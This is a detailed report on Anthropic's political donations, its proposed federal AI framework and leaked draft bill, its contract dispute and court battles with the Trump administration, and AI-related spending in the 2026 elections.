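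It is also unclear exactly what the restriction forbids, because nobody has said whether it should be read literally or according to the IRS's rules on political activity. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards, without telling them how to vote. Under a literal reading, Anthropic's money should not have paid for an advertisement like this, which praises a sitting congressman to his own voters in an election year. But the IRS might not count it as political activity, so the restriction might allow it if Public First Action follows the IRS's rules.

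### Who paid for the election work

Anthropic's leaders and staff funded campaigns with their own money. Five employees added $2.15 million to Amodei's $1 million gift to the Public First super PAC, according to Citation Needed. The largest of their gifts came from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff ($999,900), his colleague Shauna Kravec ($500,000), and Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment research ($400,000). Amodei and the five employees gave about three fifths of the $4.9 million that this super PAC had raised.

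In April 2026 the company also registered AnthroPAC, a small political action committee that collects voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and can donate directly to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Large companies commonly have such committees.

| Source and recipient | Amount | Use in elections |
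|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Public First Action, February | $20 million | Forbidden, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic to Public First Action, July | $20 million | Forbidden, according to Anthropic |
| Amodei to the Public First super PAC, May | $1 million | Allowed |
| Five other employees to the same super PAC | $2.15 million | Allowed |
| Employees to AnthroPAC | Up to $5,000 each per year | Allowed, including gifts to candidates |
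| Public First Action to its super PACs, to 16 April | About $8.5 million | Allowed; original donors unnamed |

The timing of the nonprofit's $8.5 million in transfers to super PACs suggests that Anthropic's gift may have freed other donors' money for campaigns. Citation Needed lists only one such transfer before the February gift, $50,000 to Defending Our Values in December. Between 17 and 24 February, less than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the nonprofit sent the super PACs $5.5 million, and on 16 April it sent $3 million more. However, Texas and North Carolina held their primaries in early March, so a group that wanted to influence them would have moved money in February anyway.

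Judging by its own totals, the group appears not to have needed Anthropic's money for this. Other donors had given about $60 million by 30 June. The group raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, according to Axios. Anthropic's July gift brought its total to at least $100 million.

If the group spent all of this and kept campaign work just under half of the total, it could spend almost $50 million on elections. Without Anthropic's $40 million, the legal limit would be almost $30 million. The gifts could therefore raise the limit by about $20 million, even if Public First Action spent none of that money on campaigns. The super PACs had spent $23.3 million when Citation Needed compiled its figures, which is below both limits. Anthropic's money probably made it easier for the group to spend on elections, but there is no sign that the election work depended on it.

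### The advocacy campaigns

The restriction still left Public First Action many ways to spend Anthropic's money. The day after the first gift, the group called on candidates to state their positions on AI. It wanted AI to become a standard campaign issue, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

On 17 July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). This was a sensible audience, since Republican leaders and the White House had led the push for preemption, which failed in 2025 largely because their own party was split.

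Such campaigns may also work better for this side than for its opponents. The blogger danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, argued that a public fight between two large political networks makes voters pay more attention to AI, which gives politicians more reason to follow voters, most of whom want regulation, and less to follow donors. Anthropic seems to agree, because it described its second gift as a way to "raise the salience" of the debate. But voters who want AI regulation may not care whether it comes from Congress or the California legislature, so more attention to AI does not necessarily mean more opposition to preemption.

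### The second gift and the Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic announced the second $20 million donation on 21 July, this time stating the restriction in the first paragraph. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), published the next day, also mentioned the restriction, so the confusion of February did not recur.

Anthropic had also changed what it was asking for. It had put transparency first in February, but in July it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient". Its main evidence was its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had released the model only to selected defenders so they could fix the flaws first. A disclosure law would not have stopped a less scrupulous company from releasing a similar model to the public, as long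 as the company honestly reported what the model could do.

The new demands came from the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published on 10 June. It would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold. They must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of research that could make any of these worse. It would work roughly as follows:

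1. The developer tests its models for these dangers. It publishes the results and, every six months, a report on the overall risk.
2. An independent evaluator gets access to the most capable models and the unredacted reports, and publishes its own view of whether the developer has judged the risk correctly.
3. A government agency reviews both. It can act if the developer skipped a step, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe.
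4. The agency can then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic was less definite about the last step, the power to block models, than about the others. It described a set of "possible approaches" and listed ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court. Even so, the plan went well beyond what OpenAI had proposed eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not stop a release, whereas Anthropic compared its plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft.

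The framework also contains Anthropic's fullest statement on preemption, which is that Congress should not override state law unless it passes a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported this as a response to President Trump's call for a federal law to supersede state rules. To meet Anthropic's condition, the federal law would have to be considerably stronger than any state law, since none gave officials a general power to block dangerous models.

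Even then, Congress could override state law only on functions it had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. States would keep all their other AI laws, people could still sue under state law, and courts would resolve doubtful cases in the states' favour. A company that obeyed the federal rules could still be liable under state law. The summary published with Amodei's essay called for preemption to be "surgical" and mentioned child safety and consumer protection as subjects it should not cover.

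Anthropic would accept a strict federal ceiling on state rules if it covered a narrow area. Such a ceiling could still weaken a state's rules. Anthropic's proposed framework gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does, while New York gives them 72 hours. A federal law that copied the framework would meet Anthropic's condition, which uses the framework as its benchmark, but could replace New York's deadline with one five times as long.

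### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which made it possible to compare this position with legislative text. The draft was weaker in several respects, although a spokesperson said that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

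| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Only functions that Congress expressly takes over under a very strong regime | Rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; licensing or ratings suggested | Register with the Commerce Department; the developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
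| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who can block it | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |

The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic had warned against this "evaluator shopping" in June. The draft would also have barred every other federal agency from suspending a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had earlier accused OpenAI of weakening state laws, said Anthropic's text made him "viscerally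 angry".

The leaked draft did not meet Anthropic's condition for preemption. It would have replaced state rules on outside evaluation with a looser system. The replaced rules would probably have included the independent audits in Illinois that Anthropic had publicly supported a few months before.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft was discussion text for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. He argued that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law that placed no limits on the states. The draft did preserve state liability lawsuits and state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and it took its thresholds for harm from California law.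 Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption language and to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators.

His point about votes is serious, because if no federal law can pass without some preemption, a group that refuses every compromise may get no federal safeguards. But then the value of Anthropic's bargain depends entirely on how strong the safeguards are, and a company that offers a weak version in its opening draft will probably end up with something weaker still. Mowshowitz made a similar objection, pointing out that sponsors normally use a draft bill to state what they are asking for.

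On 7 December Amodei admitted to mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him saying that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the text himself. His account makes a deliberate retreat from the framework less likely. It also means that the company's lobbyists were offering Congress terms on its central policy that he had not checked.

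### Undisclosed donors

Public First Action campaigns for openness about AI but conceals most of its own funding. Transformer calculated in April that at least $5.5 million of the money the group had sent to super PACs came from unnamed donors other than Anthropic. That money had to come from other donors because Anthropic's $20 million could not go to elections.

The group declined to discuss its donors. Rivera-Rodriguez replied that it was working "to elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards" and that opponents of regulation were trying to buy the election. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". The practice is common, but it can still leave voters uninformed.

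The donor's identity matters in this dispute because a voter who saw an advertisement for AI safeguards might reasonably want to know whether a worried parent or a competitor of OpenAI had paid for it. Secrecy about donors is still arguably less serious than secrecy about dangerous technology, since it only makes an advertisement harder to judge, whereas a hidden flaw in a frontier model might hurt people who had no say in building it.

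Leading the Future's super PACs disclose their donors, but in May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter campaign finance rules, complained to the FEC that two of them, American Mission and Think Big, had used shell companies to hide how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). If the complaint is correct, voters can't see where all of that money goes. With Public First Action's network, they can see much of the spending but not who paid for it.

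Anthropic's critics see the gifts as part of a wider pattern. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of the company back several organisations that warn about AI. People who fear AI are likely to fund such groups and to sympathise with Anthropic, so shared donors do not prove that the company directs the groups. But shared donors do make it harder for outsiders to treat the groups as independent of one another.

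### Do the policies serve Anthropic's interests?

In February Anthropic wrote that the four priorities were not for its own benefit as a developer, because "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had already accused it of seeking rules for its own benefit, and Citation Needed reports that other critics suspect the same. They call this regulatory capture, in which a firm obtains rules that serve it more than the public.

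In the usual form of regulatory capture, a large company asks for rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Anthropic's proposals do not fit this pattern well, because small companies would fall below the thresholds, as they do under the state frontier laws.

The framework could still affect a well-funded newcomer. Suppose a company with no revenue spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The company falls below California's threshold for a frontier developer, so it has no duties there. Under Anthropic's framework, it would have to pay for evaluations, security and reports before it had sold anything. It could afford them, and its model could be as dangerous as anyone else's, but an established developer might also see it as a worrying rival.

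Large competitors are a more plausible target. Anthropic already published safety frameworks and test results, so a law requiring them would require few changes from it, while a rival that had done less would have to catch up. The benefit is probably small, because the other leading developers published such frameworks too. But a law would also protect Anthropic from losing business to a rival that later did less on safety, and that protection would help the public too.

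The export controls are the clearest problem for Anthropic's claim. Chinese AI developers compete with Anthropic, and having fewer advanced chips would slow them down. In July the company also asked for action against distillation attacks, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has a real security argument, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But rules against copying its models would also protect its revenue, whatever their effect on safety.

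A company that cared only about profit probably wouldn't have proposed independent evaluation and a government power to block models. Anthropic trains some of the world's most capable models, so it would be among the first to have one blocked, and the framework's fines would rise with its worldwide revenue. But these proposals are good evidence of its motives only if it supports them in a form that might hurt its business. The October draft counts against Anthropic here, because it let the government act only in an emergency and only by winning in court. Mowshowitz thought that this "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests".

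Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that officials could abuse it. Mowshowitz accepts that danger but would let the government stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration gave the company good reason to fear giving an official unchecked power. The conflict also gave it a commercial reason to want the same legal protection, so the draft alone cannot show which motive was stronger.

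The gifts totaled $40 million, about 0.004% of Anthropic's value, which was close to $1 trillion by September 2026. Even a very small commercial advantage would repay that, so the size of the gifts does not show that Anthropic was acting against its interests.

Anthropic's claim that the policies do not benefit it is therefore too strong, because at least two of them, the export controls and the measures against copying, clearly do. Anthropic can better defend the narrower claim that it asked for rules that would restrict it at least as much as they restrict its competitors. A policy can also benefit both the public and the company that lobbies for it, so critics who show that Anthropic benefits still need to show that the policy itself is bad.

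### The Campaign Legal Center's objection to both camps

Some critics would object to the gifts even if Anthropic's motives were pure. In its September 2026 report, the Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterm elections. The center treats the two camps as one industry buying influence over its own regulation and compares them with oil, drug and cryptocurrency companies.

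The report's charge of an open effort to elect candidates conflicts with the restriction on Anthropic's corporate gifts, which the company had restated two months earlier. The charge fits Amodei's personal donation much better. It would also fit the company if its gifts freed up other money to spend on campaigns.

The centre's main argument does not depend on that detail. It believes that when a few rich companies and people pay for most of the debate, they decide what it is about. Carson would presumably reply that his side has public opinion behind it, which he has said is why he needs less money than Leading the Future. Polls do show that most Americans want more regulation, and spending that helps a popular view reach Congress is different from spending that blocks it.

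However, a majority that supports regulation does not necessarily support Anthropic's version of it. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Anthropic's four priorities do not mention data centres, jobs or children, although the company brought up jobs and children elsewhere in the same announcement. Public First Action has talked about children and workers in its own campaigns, so it does not simply repeat the priorities of its largest known donor.

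The centre wants fuller disclosure, stricter rules to keep outside groups independent of candidates, and eventually an end to the legal doctrine that allows unlimited corporate spending on elections. Fuller disclosure would affect Public First Action more than Leading the Future's super PACs, which already name their donors. Anthropic could provide some of this disclosure without a new law by publishing the terms of its two gifts and asking Public First Action to account for how it spent them.

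## Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration, October 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic's gift to Public First Action probably did little to cause the company's conflict with the Trump administration. Trump's AI adviser had publicly attacked Anthropic four months before the gift. The most damaging dispute was over the terms of a military contract, which the two sides had been arguing about since the autumn of 2025. The company's wider campaign for AI regulation is harder to rule out as a cause, and two federal courts disagree about whether officials punished Anthropic for speaking out.

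### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was hurting start-ups. California had enacted SB 53 with Anthropic's support two weeks earlier. Sacks's posts were the clearest attack by a named official during the conflict on Anthropic for its position on state AI laws.

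Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive replied at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). The statement listed what the company and the administration had in common. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the military, had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and was offering its AI model, Claude, to the whole federal government for $1. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had opposed only "a single proposed amendment" to Trump's budget bill, the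 ten-year moratorium, because it offered no federal alternative. He still preferred one federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but said the company had backed SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. On start-ups, he pointed out that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies.

His account of the moratorium was accurate but understated the disagreement. Stopping state AI laws was one of the administration's main AI policy goals. Within two months Trump had endorsed a second attempt in Congress and signed Executive Order 14365 against those laws.

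Sacks also called Anthropic "left-wing" and accused it of keeping Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to an AFP report published by SpaceWar. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reported that Reed Hastings, a board member, had given more than $20 million to Democrats, and that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had given $38 million to a super PAC aligned with Kamala Harris. Two former Biden officials, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, held senior jobs at the company. Amodei answered that Anthropic hired from both parties and that its advisory council included former senior Trump officials.

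Anthropic's critics were already objecting to political money before Public First Action received any, but that money came from individual backers and went to Democrats. On 4 December 2025, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington to try to repair Anthropic's relationship with the administration, as Jones reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (2025).

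### Reactions to the gift

The donation on 12 February 2026 gave the administration a clear reason for annoyance, because it funded opposition to a policy that Trump had ordered federal agencies to pursue two months earlier. But officials seem to have shown little anger about it in public. The day after the donation, AFP described the administration's view of Anthropic by citing Sacks's accusations from the autumn. Bloomberg presented the donation mainly as help for the fight against Leading the Future.

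The White House had been openly annoyed even by Leading the Future, whose policies were much closer to Trump's. NBC News's *White House irked by a new $100M pro-AI super PAC* reported the complaint that it was "inexplicable why any company would put money into the midterms" behind people with ties to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. This suggests that the White House cared at least as much about which party a donation might help as about its effect on AI policy. If so, Public First Action was a less obvious target than Anthropic's Democratic backers, since it was also running advertisements for Republican senators. But this inference rests on one episode, and the White House may have resented both groups.

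The timing of the gift is the best reason to suspect that it mattered. On 15 February, three days after the announcement, a senior administration official told Axios that the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Twelve days later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. But the official said the reason was Anthropic's insistence on limits to how the military could use its models, a dispute that was already months old.

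### The military contract

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The $200 million contract followed in July 2025. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

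In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI had made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough.

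The department objected to a supplier having any say in military decisions. Michael said in a court declaration that on 4 December, the day of Amodei's meetings in Washington, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. His alarm at this was understandable. If dozens of drones were approaching a base and only a system that chose its own targets could react fast enough, an officer would not have time to call the company. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. That policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

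On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Axios reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept similar terms. Hegseth's order came a month before the donation and also applied to Anthropic's competitors, so the demand itself cannot have been a punishment for the donation.

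Another quarrel concerned the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the one in Venezuela. Michael wrote that the episode made him wonder whether Anthropic might "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

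Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

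### The designation and the leaked memo

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Anthropic feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

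Within hours of the announcement, Amodei wrote a memo to staff, which leaked on 4 March. It contains the most direct claim by anyone involved that political money helped cause the conflict. According to The Decoder, he wrote that the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic were that "we haven't donated to Trump (while OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot)" and that the company had "supported AI regulation which is against their agenda". "Greg" is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who with his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. OpenAI had just reached its own agreement with the Pentagon when Amodei wrote the memo.

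The memo shows what Amodei believed, but he had no inside knowledge of officials' motives. He also wrote it at the worst moment of the dispute and apologised for it within days, according to Fortune (2026). Even in the memo, the reasons he reportedly gave for the dispute included Anthropic not donating to Trump, but not the $20 million it had given to Public First Action two weeks earlier.

Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that the contract dispute had become "as much about ego as AI". Hegseth's announcement partly supports this. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and wrote that it had tried to strong-arm the military.

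### Two courts on the cause

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two procurement laws. It challenged the designation under the first, a 2010 law, in the federal district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

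Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation and said Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms had prompted it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

On 27 August Lin ruled that the administration had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, one day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin did not believe Michael would have written this to a company he considered a threat.

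She also found that the government had abandoned its main technical argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change it during a military operation. The company showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not dispute this evidence.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, thought she had still gone too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business", but he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

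Lin's ruling is the strongest official finding that the administration punished Anthropic for its public statements, but those statements were about AI in war and surveillance. Lin does not mention the gift or the preemption of state laws in her account of the facts or her free speech analysis. The file the department submitted to justify its decision includes an interview Amodei gave the New York Times on 12 February, the day of the gift. Lin cites it for his comments on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

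On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found "no causal connection" between it and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his argument, which relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract in 2025. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only when the company refused the contract term. Katsas concluded that the exclusion resulted from this refusal and was "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology".

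| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Who had to prove the motive | The government, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial factor | Anthropic |
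| Main cause found | Anthropic's public criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Measures set aside | Designation upheld |

The courts were applying different laws, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They also put the burden of proof on different sides. Lin asked whether the government had shown that it would have acted without the criticism, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic had shown that the criticism was the cause. This difference matters a lot because Anthropic refused a contract and criticised the government in the same week, and when the evidence is that mixed, the side with the burden will often lose.

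Katsas's timeline can be extended to include the donation, although neither judge extended it that way. Twelve days after the donation, Hegseth was still offering to keep working with Anthropic if it accepted his terms. Three weeks after the donation, Michael still wanted a deal. Officials set on punishing the company for funding Public First Action would have had little reason to seek one. But Lin read the continued talks as a sign that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and then settle quietly. On her reading, the donation could have added to the officials' irritation, but nobody has produced a document showing that it did.

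### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat under the law.

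The majority thought the motive did not matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions", but held that training each new version gives the company the power to limit what the software will do for the military. All AI developers have that power over their models, however, and the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other developers in having said which uses it would refuse.

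On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

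The outcome will affect other companies that want to oppose the administration's AI policy. If the government can exclude a contractor without showing bad intent, an official who wanted to punish a political donation could cite an ordinary disagreement over contract terms, and the company would struggle to prove the real reason. This risk exists even if Anthropic's donation had nothing to do with its own case.

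By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Until it acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

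### Mythos, Fable and the export controls

Other parts of the government treated Anthropic differently than the Pentagon did. On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump's ban, the company announced a project to use its new Mythos model to defend software against attack, and it briefed senior officials at several agencies. Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials on 17 April. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. By 1 May the White House was considering an executive action that might have offered a way to end the dispute, but the Pentagon "hasn't dropped its disdain for the company", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

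This makes it hard to describe the administration as united by a single grievance against Anthropic. The White House started working with Anthropic again in April, when the company was still funding Public First Action and had not changed its position on preemption. It would have had no obvious reason to do that if it had wanted to punish the company for its donation or its views on state laws. The simplest explanation is that agencies wanted Mythos badly enough to overlook the dispute.

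The government also placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two advanced Anthropic models, restricting who abroad could receive them. The Washington Examiner reported that the government had lifted the controls by mid-July, after Anthropic added more safeguards.

That condition suggests officials were concerned about what the models could do in the wrong hands. Anthropic shared this concern and had itself limited the release of Mythos to selected defenders. Adding safeguards would not have satisfied an official whose real complaint was about lobbying. The second gift to Public First Action cannot have prompted the controls either, because Anthropic announced it on 21 July, after the government had lifted them. These are inferences from the reported condition and the order of events, and the earlier hostility may still have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic than against a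 rival.

The episode also fits poorly with the administration's preference for light regulation, because the government restricted a company's most capable models until the company made them safer. Anthropic had proposed in June that Congress give an agency a similar power over all dangerous frontier models, with rules about when the agency could use it.

### Trump's statements in the autumn

Trump's public position on the risks of AI changed during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

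In early November Trump went further, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A task force and a few remarks did not amount to a new policy, and Executive Order 14365 remained in force. But Trump now accepted some guardrails and was arguing about how strict they should be, which he had not been doing in September.

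This brought him somewhat closer to Anthropic, though the two sides had already agreed on some points. In October 2025, Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) listed "a shared preference for a national AI standard" among the points on which Amodei claimed agreement. Both sides also want the United States to stay ahead of China, but Amodei thinks the greater danger is selling American chips to Chinese data centres, while Trump's officials have worried more about state laws slowing American companies down.

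Anthropic and the Trump administration still disagree about whether state AI laws should stand until Congress acts and how strict a national standard should be. Anthropic called for a "robust" federal framework when it announced its first gift in February, and in November Trump used "robust" to describe the kind of regulation he opposes.

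## AI money in the 2026 primaries and general election

The next Congress may decide whether state AI laws survive, and both political networks tried to influence who was elected to it in 2026. AI-focused super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats by election day, 3 November, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) by Molly White, a technology writer who compiles the Citation Needed tallies. Of that, $50.2 million was meant to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. The Democratic figure is larger partly because White appears to count an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats in the race. The biggest example is Leading the Future's $8.2 million campaign against Alex Bores in New York.

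Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $37.6 million in spending by the Leading the Future network across 50 races. The Public First network had spent $23.3 million across 14 races by October, and more than half went to Bores. Smaller groups on both sides spent most of the remaining AI money.

Some of the trackers' totals differ. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses Transformer's figures, which show $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation, for a total of $72.3 million. Transformer's total for the industry's side is almost $10 million lower than White's figure for Leading the Future alone, although both trackers rely on FEC filings. By Transformer's count, the groups that want more regulation spent more on candidates, even though Leading the Future's super PACs had raised far more than Public First's.

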